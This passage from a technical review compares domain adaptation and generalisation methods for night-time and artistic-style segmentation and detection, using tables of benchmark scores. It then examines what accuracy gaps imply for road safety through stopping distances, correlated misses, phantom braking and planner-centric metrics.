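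The program does this only for eight classes of surface and scenery, including sky and vegetation. Li and colleagues tested the parts on ACDC's validation images with three training runs each. Mixing raised DAFormer's mean from 62.6 to 64.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 across runs. Mixing between different classes, with the labels changed to match, lowered the mean to 60.5.

The paper's best model combines intra-class mixing with MIC and HRDA, and its backbone comes from DINOv3, a family of models pretrained on a huge collection of unlabelled web images. It scored 75.7 on the ACDC test set, 1.9 points above the previous best, WA2Net. Switching to the DINOv3 backbone added about 3.5 points to the original MIC's score of 70.4, and mixing added another 1.3 to 2.0, so the backbone accounts for more of the improvement. Mixing also improved MIC with an older backbone, by 1.5 points on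 the validation images, so its benefit does not depend on DINOv3.

Li and colleagues give no separate score for night. They report that the gains come mainly from fog and snow, and that the method seems less effective on ACDC's night images and on Dark Zurich, where sky and vegetation are hard to tell apart. The results by class are consistent with this, as the new model is better than WA2Net on persons (77.2 against 72.8) and riders (60.4 against 50.2) but far worse on sky (77.4 against 95.6). Its record score on ACDC as a whole is therefore no reason to choose it for night driving, though its clear lead on people would be a reason if it also held at night.

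### Paintings with image tags

The scenes in comics can't be photographed, so methods for art can't pair each image with a photo of the same scene. They often use image-level tags instead, which many collections already have.

Inoue and colleagues adapt a detector in two steps. They first train it further on photographs that CycleGAN has repainted in the target style, with the original boxes. The detector then looks for objects in the tagged pictures. For each tag, the program keeps only the most confident box of that class and uses it as a pseudo-label for another round of training. The repainted pictures have accurate boxes but an imperfect style, while the tagged pictures are real art with less accurate boxes. The mAP scores with SSD300 were:

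| Training | Clipart1k | Watercolor2k | Comic2k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 26.8 | 49.6 | 24.9 |
| With repainted photographs | 38.0 | 50.4 | 29.8 |
| With tagged pictures | 36.4 | 54.0 | 32.9 |
| With both, in that order | 46.0 | 54.3 | 37.2 |
| Oracle | 55.4 | 58.4 | 46.4 |

On all three sets, the gain from using both steps is close to the sum of their separate gains, which suggests that they correct different errors. An analysis of the clip-art results supports this, since repainting mainly improved detections with low confidence, while the tags greatly reduced confusion between classes. But tags alone are not enough to build a detector. Two detectors trained only on the tagged clip art scored 4.4 and 7.8.

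The weak point is that each tag gets only one box. Comics average 3.2 objects but only 1.1 classes per picture, so a typical pseudo-label marks one person out of about three, and the training treats the other two as background. The adapted detectors also miss small objects, merge overlapping ones and sometimes box only the most distinctive part, such as a face. The benefit also depends on the detector, and Faster R-CNN rose from 26.2 to only 34.9 on clip art. Inoue and colleagues think SSD300 gained more because its training randomly enlarges and shrinks images, which makes it less sensitive to faulty boxes.

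H2FA R-CNN, a later method for tagged pictures, aligns the two domains in the backbone, the proposal network and the final classifier, and uses the tags to guide this alignment by class. It scored 59.9 on Watercolor2k, compared with 54.3 for the two-step method, but part of the difference may come from its use of a different detector.

### Teachers for detectors

Teacher-student training also works for detectors. It is usually called "mean teacher" there, because the teacher is an average of past students. UMT, which reached 58.1 on Watercolor2k without tags, combines it with repainting. Its teacher labels paintings that an image translator has made to look like photographs, and the student learns to find the same objects in the original paintings.

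In the detection version of MIC, Hoyer and colleagues train the student on only some of the teacher's boxes. They remove duplicates, discard boxes with a confidence below 0.8 and weight the rest by confidence. They also hide only half of the image, because hiding 70% could cover an object completely.

The threshold keeps out many false boxes but also leaves some real objects unlabelled. If a night image shows ten pedestrians and the teacher finds four with enough confidence, the other six have no box. Standard detector training then treats them as background, so the student learns to miss the pedestrians who are hardest to see. A lower threshold would include more of them, along with more false boxes.

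Small and distant objects remain a weakness. In *Ultra*, Wang and colleagues report results for 2PCNet, a teacher-student detector designed for day-to-night adaptation. When adapted from clear BDD100K images to ACDC, it reached an AP of 16.6 by the stricter measure, but only 6.0 on small objects. Training it jointly with a network that restores degraded images raised these scores to 18.9 and 7.7.

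### How wrong pseudo-labels reinforce themselves

Suppose a model gives a pixel of black sky a probability of 0.60 for building and 0.40 for sky. The pseudo-label is "building", and training on it raises that probability. With one choice of step size, the probability rises to 0.69, 0.75 and 0.80 over three steps. The teacher's prediction shifts the same way, and the pixel eventually passes the confidence threshold, which gives the whole image more weight. The model has become more certain of a wrong answer without any new evidence. If it had started at 0.40 for building and 0.60 for sky, the same process would have strengthened the correct answer.

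Self-training therefore tends to reinforce whatever the model mostly predicts at the start. If the model labels most of the night sky correctly, it can extend this to the remaining patches, because they have similar features, but if it gets most of the sky wrong, it will probably start mislabelling the patches it had right. Hoyer and colleagues describe a related bias towards common classes, and they show the network rare classes more often during training, partly to counter it.

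Inoue and colleagues repeated their second step on Clipart1k without tags to measure how much the results suffered. They kept only the most confident box in each picture, whatever its class. The mAP of the photograph-trained detector fell from 26.8 to 25.3, whereas using tags had raised it to 36.4. The fall was larger for the detector trained on repainted photographs, from 38.0 to 32.7. Its average precision dropped from 53.0 to 39.3 for buses and from 39.5 to 24.5 for tables.

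Inaccurate pseudo-labels, which Inoue and colleagues blame, can't be the whole explanation, because the better detector should have produced better labels, yet its accuracy fell more. Clip-art pictures have 3.2 objects on average, so one box per picture leaves most objects unlabelled, and a better detector has more correct detections to unlearn. Using the tags gave each picture about 1.7 boxes on average as well as the right classes, and the experiment doesn't separate these two benefits.

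Errors can also pass back and forth between two networks. In *Ultra*, Wang and colleagues describe how a restoration network may add plausible details that were never in the scene, such as windows in a dark sky. The segmentation network then confidently labels a building there, and this label guides the next restoration. They let one network influence the other only if doing so lowers a loss based on the model's own certainty and its trusted pseudo-labels. This should stop some uncertain errors, but a confident mistake also lowers that loss. Their full method added just 0.6 points on ACDC's validation images.

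### Noticing the failure without target labels

The share of confident pixels is the easiest number to watch, because the training program already calculates it. A share that stays low suggests that the model is learning little from the target images. But the share rises in failing runs as well as successful ones, as the black sky example shows, so a rise is a good sign only if the results of the following checks don't get worse at the same time.

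The share of the image that each class occupies is more informative. Every few thousand steps, the tester runs the model on the same few hundred unlabelled night images and counts the pixels in each class. A street has about as much sky at night as by day, so if the model finds 20% sky in daytime photographs of a route and 2% at night, it is labelling most of the night sky as something else. This check would probably have exposed AdaptSegNet's failure without any labels. It misses errors that cancel out, such as road and pavement swapped in equal amounts.

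With paired day and night images, the tester can compare the two predictions pixel by pixel for everything that doesn't move. The pairs must come from a route kept out of training. MGCDA, DANNet and Refign all use such pairs to produce their labels, so good agreement on the training pairs would prove little.

Another check is to repaint labelled source images that the model hasn't trained on as night scenes, then compute an mIoU against their real labels. The score will be too high, as results on simulated night images usually are, but a steady fall during training is a clear warning.

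Comparing two models trained with different seeds gives a minimum for their average error rate. Wherever the two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 12% of the pixels, their average error rate must be at least 6%. Agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right, because both models start from the same daytime data and may make the same mistakes.

For a detector, the tester counts the boxes per class above a fixed confidence. If the number of pedestrians detected in the same night images falls from one checkpoint to the next, the detector is either producing fewer false alarms or missing more people, and looking at a few dozen of the lost boxes usually shows which. For tagged art, the tester can also set some pictures aside and count how often the detector finds at least one object for each tag.

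## Preparing a model without any target images

A carmaker entering a new country may not yet have night or fog recordings from roads there, so it has no target images for unsupervised adaptation. It can still prepare a model by varying the training images, varying the features that the network computes from them, or starting from a backbone pretrained on a much wider range of pictures. The first two methods depend on a guess about what the target will look like, while the third depends on what the pretraining images contain.

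### Varying the training images

The simplest method is augmentation. If the same car appears in training in normal colours, in grey, and slightly blurred, the network can't rely on one exact colour or sharpness.

Michaelis and colleagues, who built Cityscapes-C, tried a stronger version in 2019, repainting the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, as Geirhos and colleagues had done for classification. Detectors trained on both ordinary and repainted images did better on corrupted images from Pascal VOC, COCO and Cityscapes. Training on repainted images alone lowered scores on clean photographs. None of the corruptions tested resembles night, so the result doesn't show whether stylised training helps after dark.

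DIV, a method from 2024, makes strong random changes to images and adds a loss term that penalises the detector for treating the changed and unchanged versions differently. On the clear-day detection benchmark, a plain Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-101 backbone has an mAP of 34.4 on clear nights and 12.4 on rainy nights. *Simulating Distribution Dynamics* lists DIV at 42.5 and 24.1 with the same backbone. On Watercolor2k, the mAP rises from 45.6 to 57.4, although the changes were not designed to look like watercolours.

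More variety in the training images does not always help. In *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation*, Zhao, Zang and colleagues (2026) added two kinds of augmentation to CAT-Seg, a segmentation model that takes class names as text. They trained it on Cityscapes and tested it on ACDC's images of bad conditions. DGInStyle, which generates extra street scenes with a diffusion model, raised the mIoU from 38.9 to 42.5. AdvStyle, which searches for style changes that the network handles poorly, lowered it to 37.2. With a larger backbone, DGInStyle added only 1.9 points, so a larger pretrained model seems to provide some of the same benefit already.

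A second sensor can also add information during training. Magrini and colleagues pair each training image with data from an event camera, which works better in the dark than an ordinary camera. The network learns to predict the event camera's features from the ordinary image, and after training it no longer needs the event camera. With simulated event data, this added only the 0.7 points mentioned earlier on Dark Zurich's validation images. Forcing the two sets of features to be equal, instead of predicting one from the other, lowered the mIoU from 19.6 to 17.7.

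Real event data helped much more in another of their experiments, where the model had to detect flying drones. AP50 rose from 1.7 to 22.2 on night recordings, but only from 5.0 to 6.1 in almost complete darkness, because the ordinary image contained hardly any trace of the drone.

### Varying the features

Changing the features inside the network is cheaper than repainting images. A feature map has many channels, each of which responds to one kind of pattern, and a change of lighting or style often shifts a whole channel. Many methods therefore replace a channel's mean μ and standard deviation σ with new values:

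F′ = σ_new · (F − μ) / σ + μ_new.

Suppose a channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, and a car's wheel produces a value of 18. If the mean changes to 4 and the standard deviation to 1, the wheel's value becomes 6. It is still two standard deviations above the mean, so the pattern remains, but with much weaker contrast. The detector then trains on the changed features with the original boxes.

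CLIP the Gap, a method from 2023, uses language to choose the changes. It relies on CLIP, a model that represents images and sentences as vectors in the same space, with matching pairs close together. Subtracting the vector for a clear day from the vector for "driving on a rainy night" gives a direction from one condition to the other. The method learns changes that move the features of daytime images in this direction. It needs no target images, but the developer has to name the conditions in advance.

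With ResNet-101, CLIP the Gap reached 36.9 on clear nights, a gain of 2.5 points, and 38.5 in fog, a gain of 6.5. Papers report different scores for it on art. Kondapaneni and colleagues list 33.5 for Watercolor2k and 43.4 for Comic2k, while *Simulating Distribution Dynamics* lists 50.7 and 29.4. The second pair is more believable, because the other detectors tested on both sets score much higher on watercolours than on comics.

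This kind of training does not require language. NP, which changes channel statistics at random and uses no text, scored 53.3 on watercolours, compared with 50.7 for CLIP the Gap. On comics and clip art, NP scored about one point lower than CLIP the Gap.

### Gradual blur and noise

*Simulating Distribution Dynamics* describes LTFE, a method that imitates the gradual way weather usually changes. During training, it blurs the features of the network's first layer in eight steps and adds noise at each step. The blur width at step t is 1.2^t, growing from 1.2 to 4.3, while the noise strength falls from 0.16 to 0.04. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, processes the resulting sequence. A "liquid" network, whose parameters change continuously with its input, then produces a small filter that adjusts the original features. At test time, the detector takes two of these steps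 on each new image.

LTFE raised the mAP of its Faster R-CNN on clear nights from 35.4 to 43.1. The blur and noise alone contributed 1.4 points, and most of the rest came with the two networks that adjust the features. The score on clear days rose more, from 49.2 to 58.4, so the gap between day and night grew from 13.8 to 15.3 points. LTFE improved the detector overall, including at night, but did not make it less sensitive to darkness.

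The paper describes LTFE as superior in all four unseen conditions, but its table shows that an older method, G-NAS, scored higher on clear nights with ResNet-101 (45.0).

### Pulling distorted objects back

The same four researchers propose a different approach in *Prototype-Anchored Generalized Manifold Regression for Unknown-Domain Object Detection* (2026). Their method, MR-DCoT, distorts the features of an object and trains the network to undo the damage:

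1. Two small networks split the first-layer features into a "style" part and a "content" part.
2. Text prompts that grow from a word to a phrase to a sentence, for example from "sunny" to "driving on a rainy night", set new channel statistics for the style.
3. A diffusion process blurs the content and partly restores it.
4. For each class, the detector learns a prototype, a vector that represents a typical object of that class. A loss pulls the features of each distorted object towards the prototype of its class, and towards the features of the same object before the distortion.

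The part of the loss that uses the prototypes is

L = −log( exp(s_true / 0.1) / Σ_k exp(s_k / 0.1) ),

where s_k is the similarity between the object's features and the prototype of class k, and s_true is the similarity for the correct class. Suppose there are only two classes, and a distorted pedestrian has a similarity of 0.8 with "person" and 0.6 with "rider". The fraction is then 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the distortion reverses the two similarities, the loss jumps to 2.13, which pushes the network hard to correct the mix-up. At test time the detector leaves out the text and the distortions.

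In the LTFE paper, the same researchers objected that naming the target conditions in text prompts contradicts the idea of an unknown domain. But MR-DCoT's prompts mention rain and night, so it belongs with the methods that are given a text description of the target.

The table compares these methods using the same detector, Faster R-CNN. SE-COT, the predecessor of MR-DCoT, uses only the text prompts. Swin-T is a small Transformer backbone.

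| Method | Backbone | Clear day | Clear night | Watercolor2k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 48.1 | 34.4 | 45.6 |
| CLIP the Gap | ResNet-101 | 51.3 | 36.9 | 50.7 |
| DIV | ResNet-101 | 52.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| SE-COT | ResNet-101 | 55.4 | 42.0 | 57.5 |
| LTFE | ResNet-101 | 58.4 | 43.1 | 58.2 |
| MR-DCoT | ResNet-101 | 56.2 | 47.4 | 60.3 |
| SE-COT | Swin-T | 64.4 | 52.7 | 60.7 |
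| LTFE | Swin-T | 64.2 | 53.1 | 61.3 |
| MR-DCoT | Swin-T | 65.1 | 54.6 | 63.2 |

Unlike LTFE, MR-DCoT narrows the gap between day and night scores. With ResNet-101, the gap is 8.8 points, compared with 13.7 for the plain detector.

Much of MR-DCoT's gain can be had with a simpler method, DIV's strong augmentation with a consistency loss. With Swin-T, the plain detector scores 43.4 on clear nights. The simpler method raises this to 48.5 and the full MR-DCoT to 54.6, so augmentation accounts for 5.1 of the 11.2 points gained. On rainy nights it accounts for 5.6 of 8.9.

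In the paper's breakdown of the method, the version with text prompts and prototypes but no blurring has exactly the same four scores as SE-COT, which has no prototypes. That row needs caution, because either the prototypes add nothing without the blurring or the researchers reused the older scores.

A method with a higher mAP can also do worse on a common class. At rainy dusk with ResNet-101, MR-DCoT's mAP is 3.0 points above SE-COT's, but its AP for cars is 59.3 compared with 74.3. Pedestrians on rainy nights remain hard for every version to detect, and the Swin-T detector's AP for them is only 33.3.

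The researchers also applied MR-DCoT to segmentation. Trained on Cityscapes, it scored 27.2 on ACDC's night validation images, compared with 18.3 for their source-only model. The older DeepLab-v2 scored 30.1 on ACDC's night test images without MR-DCoT. The two sets of images differ, but the comparison suggests that part of the gain came from starting with a weak network.

### Starting from a large pretrained backbone

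A better backbone can do as much as an elaborate training method. *Prototype-Anchored Generalized Manifold Regression for Unknown-Domain Object Detection* includes a detector with DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. Without any method for generalisation, it scores 65.3 on clear days, almost the same as MR-DCoT with Swin-T. The two differ in other conditions:

| Detector | Clear night | Rainy dusk | Rainy night | Foggy day |
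|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN with Swin-T and MR-DCoT | 54.6 | 53.2 | 36.4 | 48.3 |
| DINOv2 detector, ordinary training | 52.5 | 51.4 | 41.7 | 55.2 |
| DINOv2 detector with MR-DCoT | 62.4 | 63.7 | 46.9 | 58.2 |
| DINOv2 detector with Cauvis | 61.2 | 64.6 | 47.6 | 56.5 |

The pretrained backbone helps most in fog and on rainy nights. Special training still adds about ten points on clear nights, so the two approaches complement each other. Cauvis, another method for unseen conditions, scores higher than MR-DCoT in both rainy conditions but lower on clear nights and in fog.

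Cityscapes has only 2,975 training images, and training every weight of a large backbone on them can overwrite what the backbone learned from millions of other images. Developers therefore often leave most of the weights unchanged. Rein adds small trainable modules between the frozen layers, while SoMA adjusts only minor components of the existing weights.

In *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation*, Bai, Zhuge and colleagues (2026) combine two frozen backbones, CLIP for knowledge of what things are and DINOv2 for finer detail about where they are. They use a Fourier transform to separate each feature map into slow and rapid changes across the image, and assume that light, weather and style mainly affect the slow changes. They then normalise the whole map with the mean and standard deviation of the slow part, which reduces the effect of lighting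 without discarding sharp edges.

Their model scores 67.6 on BDD100K and 78.5 on Mapillary, a collection of street photographs, when it is trained on real images from Cityscapes. When it is trained on computer-generated streets, it scores 5.1 points lower on BDD100K (62.5) and 6.5 points lower on Mapillary (72.0). The BDD100K score is weak evidence of how well the model works at night, because few of that dataset's images with pixel labels show night scenes.

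DINOv3 added about 3.5 points on ACDC in the experiments with intra-class mixing, but those models also trained on unlabelled target images. The gain without such images could be larger or smaller.

### Models that read class names

An open-vocabulary model can look for classes that had no labels in its training images. CAT-Seg, for example, turns each small region of an image and each class name into a vector and measures how similar they are. This produces one similarity map per class, which further layers refine. To look for traffic cones, the user adds "traffic cone" to the list of names.

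Domain shift also degrades these maps. Zhao and colleagues show that the map for "sky" becomes noisier as conditions get worse, with high values spreading over unrelated parts of the scene. CAT-Seg's cleaning step lets regions exchange information, which can spread the errors further.

Their own model, S²-Corr, reads the regions one after another and gradually forgets earlier ones. In simplified form, its memory h after region t is

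h_t = A · h_(t−1) + B · x_t,

where x_t is the new information. If A is 0.8, an error from ten regions back has a weight of 0.8^10, or about 0.11. The real model learns how quickly to forget, and it also uses prompts that mention night and rain.

Zhao and colleagues tested several models on 1,600 ACDC images with all 19 classes:

| Model | Training with pixel labels | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-DINOiser | None | 25.3 |
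| ProxyCLIP | None | 31.0 |
| CAT-Seg | COCO, 118,000 images, 171 classes | 30.3 |
| CAT-Seg | Cityscapes, 2,975 images, 7 classes | 48.5 |
| S²-Corr | Cityscapes, 2,975 images, 7 classes | 54.3 |

CAT-Seg did far better when trained on a small set of street scenes than on a set of everyday photographs forty times larger, even though the larger set covers 17 of the 19 classes. S²-Corr comes close to the 56.8 of the SegFormer-based source-only network, which trained with labels for all 19 classes. However, that network was scored on ACDC's test images, while Zhao and colleagues tested on its training images. Their figures also combine all four bad conditions, so it isn't possible to tell from them how well the models work at night.

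### A diffusion backbone with captions

Few methods have scores on both Cityscapes to Dark Zurich and Pascal VOC to Watercolor2k. TADP, the method of Kondapaneni and colleagues, does. Its backbone is Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures with the help of a caption. TADP uses it to analyse an image instead of creating one:

1. An encoder compresses the image into a smaller array of numbers.
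2. BLIP-2, a captioning model, writes a sentence about the image, and a text encoder turns the sentence into vectors.
3. The denoising network processes the image and the caption once, without added noise.
4. TADP collects the network's features at several scales, and its attention maps, which show how strongly each part of the image responds to each word.
5. A segmentation or detection head turns these into class labels or boxes.

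The backbone and the head train together on labelled source images.

Captions matter because their wording affects the features the network produces. An earlier method gave the network the names of all possible classes for every image, including absent ones. This scored 83.1 on Pascal VOC segmentation, while captions from BLIP-2 scored 87.1. Listing exactly the classes present in each image, which requires the true labels, scored 89.9.

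Leaving out a class does more harm than adding a wrong one. In a short training run on ADE20K, the model scored 63.3 with a perfect list of class names. Adding wrong names until half the list was false lowered the score to 55.2, while leaving out half of the true names lowered it to 50.2. This could be a weakness at night, when a captioner may miss a pedestrian in a dark coat.

To prepare a model for a new domain, Kondapaneni and colleagues named the target style in the training captions, so a daytime street photo might have the caption "a dark night photo of a car". They also tried naming similar styles (fog when the target was night, constructivism when it was watercolour) and unrelated ones (watercolour for night, dashcam for watercolour).

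Two further versions did see unlabelled target images, 500 from Dark Zurich's training set or five from each art set. Textual Inversion learns a new "word" for the style of these images, and DreamBooth also adjusts the diffusion model itself. The scores were:

| Caption style | Saw target images | Dark Zurich validation, mIoU | Nighttime Driving, mIoU | Watercolor2k, AP | Watercolor2k, AP50 | Comic2k, AP |
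|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 42.8 | 57.5 | 42.1 | 72.1 | 31.1 |
| Target style | No | 39.1 | 56.9 | 43.5 | 72.2 | 31.9 |
| Similar style | No | 41.9 | 56.9 | 42.0 | 71.5 | 31.8 |
| Unrelated style | No | 42.3 | 55.1 | 42.2 | 71.9 | 32.0 |
| Textual Inversion | Yes | 41.4 | 60.8 | 43.2 | 72.2 | 33.2 |
| DreamBooth | Yes | 38.9 | 60.4 | 43.2 | 72.2 | 32.9 |

Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that captions aligned with the target domain improve results there, but the support for this is weak. Naming the style in the caption raised the strict AP on watercolours by 1.4 points but the AP50 by only 0.1. On Dark Zurich it lowered the mIoU by 3.7 points, and calling a street scene a watercolour painting worked better than calling it a night photograph.

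The network may have learned to connect the words "dark night" with bright daytime streets, because the caption was paired with those images. But the art experiments have the same mismatch without the same harm, so this can't be the full explanation. The result could also be due to chance, because Dark Zurich has only 50 validation images and the paper gives one score per version.

The paper's text and tables also disagree about Nighttime Driving. The text gives plain captions a score of 60.8, but the table lists that score under Textual Inversion and gives plain captions 57.5. The table is probably right, because the paper says elsewhere that the best aligned captions add 3.3 points, which is the difference between the two scores. Plain captions would then beat the earlier method, Refign with DAFormer, by 0.7 points, not the 4.0 stated in the introduction.

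TADP's result with plain captions is still impressive because it matches HRDA, which trains on unlabelled night images from Zurich. Wang and colleagues list HRDA at 42.1 on the same validation images. TADP trained on none of those unlabelled images, although its web pretraining almost certainly included other night scenes. TADP is also a heavy model for a car, with 862 million parameters and about 2.2 trillion operations per 512 × 512-pixel image.

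### Whether gains on art carry over to night

On both standard pairs, TADP's scores from 2023 are higher than the 2026 scores without target images described above:

| Pair | Method without target images | Year | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes to Dark Zurich validation | SegFormer with event data in training | 2026 | 20.3 mIoU |
| | TADP, plain captions | 2023 | 42.8 mIoU |
| Pascal VOC to Watercolor2k | MR-DCoT with Swin-T | 2026 | 63.2 AP50 |
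| | TADP, plain captions | 2023 | 72.1 AP50 |

The newer methods use much smaller backbones, so the table does not show that their training techniques are worse. For comparison, the 2026 method of Wang and colleagues, which uses unlabelled night images, reaches 52.8 on Dark Zurich's validation images.

Among the six ResNet-101 detectors compared earlier, those that score better on watercolours also tend to score better at night. The correlation is 0.97, and the two rankings differ only in the order of DIV and SE-COT, which are almost level. But researchers are more likely to publish a method that improves both benchmarks, and each method trains one detector for watercolours and another for night scenes. The correlation therefore shows that some training methods work for both problems, not that a detector good at paintings will be good at night.

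Benelmostafa and Baroud give a less selective comparison, because they tested nine ways of changing features with the same small detector. All nine improved its score on Watercolor2k, but seven lowered its average score on a separate set of inspection images in rain, fog and snow. Across the nine methods and the unmodified detector, the correlation between the watercolour and weather scores is only about 0.2. This evidence is limited too, because the weather images contain no night driving and the detector was poor at art even after the improvements.

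Replacing ResNet-101 with Swin-T, a stronger backbone, adds 7 to 11 points on clear nights for SE-COT, LTFE and MR-DCoT, but only about 3 on watercolours. TADP's captions can raise one score and lower the other. Results on art are therefore a reasonable way to find methods worth trying at night, but a developer should choose between those methods by testing them on real night images from a public dataset, even if there are none yet from the roads where the car will drive.

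## What a benchmark gap says about danger on the road

A car using a model whose mIoU falls by 30 points at night may be less safe in the dark, but the score supports that conclusion only under several conditions. The errors must involve people or vehicles that the car could hit. They must happen while there is still time to brake, and last long enough to delay the braking. The rest of the car, including its other sensors and its planner (the software that chooses its path and speed), must also fail to make up for them.

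### Where the 30 points come from

Of the 19 Cityscapes classes, 11 are scenery, poles and signs, and 8 are people and vehicles. If the IoU of every class in the first group falls by 52 points and the people and vehicle classes stay the same, the mIoU falls by 30. The car might then have trouble with kerbs and traffic lights, but it would detect other road users as well as before. If a model instead stops recognising pedestrians, and its IoU for persons falls from 80 to 0, its mIoU falls by only 4.2 points. Pixel accuracy is even less useful here, because road and sky fill so much of a street image.

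Within the person class, people close to the camera affect the score most. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a person 1.7 m tall is 340 pixels high at 10 m and 85 pixels high at 40 m. The width shrinks by the same factor, so the nearer person covers 16 times as many pixels. If a scene has one person at 10 m and four at 40 m, a model that labels the near one perfectly and misses the other four has found only one person in five, but its IoU is 16/20, or 0.80.

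A detector's recall would count those five people equally, wherever they are. Philion, Kar and Fidler point out in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) that missing a parked car far away lowers a detector's score as much as missing a car that brakes hard just ahead.

### Detecting a person in time

A car travelling at speed v, with a delay t before it brakes and a deceleration a, needs a distance of

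d = v·t + v² / (2a)

to stop. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, a delay of 0.5 s uses up 6.9 m, and braking at 7 m/s² takes another 13.8 m. The total is about 21 m. With the same delay and braking, other speeds give:

| Speed | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.2 m | 5.0 m | 9 m |
| 50 km/h | 6.9 m | 13.8 m | 21 m |
| 70 km/h | 9.7 m | 27.0 m | 37 m |
| 100 km/h | 13.9 m | 55.1 m | 69 m |

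Suppose a detector first finds a pedestrian at 30 m by day and at 22 m by night. A car travelling at 50 km/h stops in time in both cases. If the detector instead first finds the pedestrian at 15 m by night, the car hits the pedestrian at about 32 km/h. The distance at which a detector first finds a person reliably is therefore more informative than its average overlap with the true boxes (IoU). In the scene with five people, the model with an IoU of 0.80 found only the person at 10 m, who is too close for a car at 50 km/h to stop in time.

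A single detection is usually not enough to start an emergency stop, because it might be a false alarm. *CarlaNCAP* (2025), a set of simulated accident scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists, counts a person as perceived only after they are detected in three consecutive frames. At ten frames per second, the wait from the first frame to the third adds 0.2 s, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 m.

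Dark Zurich can't be used to measure this distance. Its labelled test images are up to 50 m apart on the route, so a car could detect a pedestrian, brake and stop between one image and the next.

The danger of a perception failure depends on where it happens as well as how fast the car is driving. In the simulations in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), the same probability of failure reduced safety more on the open road than at intersections when the car drove fast, but the reverse was true at low speed.

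### Misses that last

Cars track objects from frame to frame, so a single missed frame rarely matters. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector misses the car in 10% of frames, the probability of 14 misses in a row would be 0.1^14, or one in 100 trillion, if misses were independent.

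That calculation assumes that each frame is an independent attempt. But a dark coat that blends into a wall in one frame still blends into it a tenth of a second later. Suppose that after each miss the next frame is also a miss with probability 0.9, while the overall miss rate stays at 10%. The probability that the detector misses a given run of 14 frames is then 0.1 × 0.9^13, or about 2.5%. A benchmark of separate images gives this detector the same recall as one whose misses are independent.

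Long runs of misses do occur in recorded data. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a vehicle in the test car's own lane that had no matching detection for about 16 seconds. The paper counts a box as a miss if its centre is more than 2 m off, so the detector may have detected the vehicle but put it in the wrong place.

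Much shorter gaps can be dangerous. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulates a car following another on a highway. When the perception system lost the car in front for more than 0.4 s, 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. The controller treated the reappearing car as a new object, which delayed braking by an average of 0.6 s, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 17 m. The gaps came from deliberate interference with the lidar, but a controller that treats every reappearing car as new would also lose time after a gap caused by darkness.

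A tester using video should therefore follow each pedestrian through the whole approach and report the longest run of misses and the distance of the first reliable detection. To estimate the error, the tester should resample whole approaches instead of frames.

### Obstacles that aren't there

A car that brakes hard for an object that isn't there may be hit from behind. The usual scores don't account for the position of false detections either. Philion and colleagues note that a detector that always reports a false object directly in front of the car gets about the same mAP as one that reports it 30 m behind.

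Kaul and colleagues estimate how much braking a false object would demand. For a stationary one at distance R, the required deceleration is

a = v² / (2(R − v·t)).

A car travelling at 8 m/s with a phantom 25 m ahead and a delay of 0.3 s must decelerate at 1.4 m/s² to stop before reaching it, which is mild braking. But one phantom in the data lasted 19 seconds. Multiplying the average deceleration by that duration gives a speed loss of 7.2 m/s, nearly all of the car's speed. This is an estimate from a recording, and no planner braked.

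They applied the method to three 3D detectors on nuScenes, a dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore. Two of the detectors use lidar alone and BEVFusion also uses cameras. The table counts each car once, however many frames the error lasts:

| Detector | False cars | Total needless speed loss (m/s) | Missed cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 36,239 | 60,242 | 3,252 |
| CenterPoint | 40,172 | 39,955 | 3,554 |
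| BEVFusion | 3,440 | 4,723 | 3,865 |

CenterPoint makes more false car detections than AB3DMOT but would cause a third less needless braking. BEVFusion would cause by far the least needless braking, but it misses the most cars. Some of these differences come from using the same confidence threshold for all three detectors, which suits some better than others.

Depending on the detector and the dataset, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues set for danger. The method ignores lanes, so it also rates many harmless errors as dangerous. About 90% of the missed nuScenes cars that it rated critical were not in the test car's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend the method for finding cases worth a closer look, but not for certifying safety.

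### Comparing scores with driving

A planner-centred metric measures how much perception errors change what the car would do. Philion and colleagues trained a neural network to predict where a car will be over the next four seconds, given a map and the surrounding objects. They run it once with the true objects and once with the detector's. Their metric, PKL, adds up the differences between the two predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

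D = Σ p_true · log(p_true / p_detected).

Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.9 to driving on and 0.1 to stopping when it receives the true objects. A phantom in the lane changes these to 0.2 and 0.8, a divergence of 1.15. A phantom on the pavement changes them only to 0.88 and 0.12, a divergence of 0.002.

To test PKL, Philion and colleagues chose scenes where it disagreed with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in position, size, direction and speed. They asked crowd workers which of two sets of errors was more dangerous, and 79% of 730 answers agreed with PKL. This shows that PKL matches people's intuition about danger, but the errors weren't tested in actual driving. PKL also depends on the planner used to compute it, and *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that scores from such metrics are comparable only when they come from the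 same planner.

A closed-loop test goes further, because the car acts on what it perceives and its actions change what it sees next. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, put 16 lidar detectors into the same simulated car and let each drive 36 routes of about 1.5 km in the CARLA simulator. They then calculated how closely each offline score tracked the results. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations:

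| Offline score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| AP | 0.81 | 0.90 |
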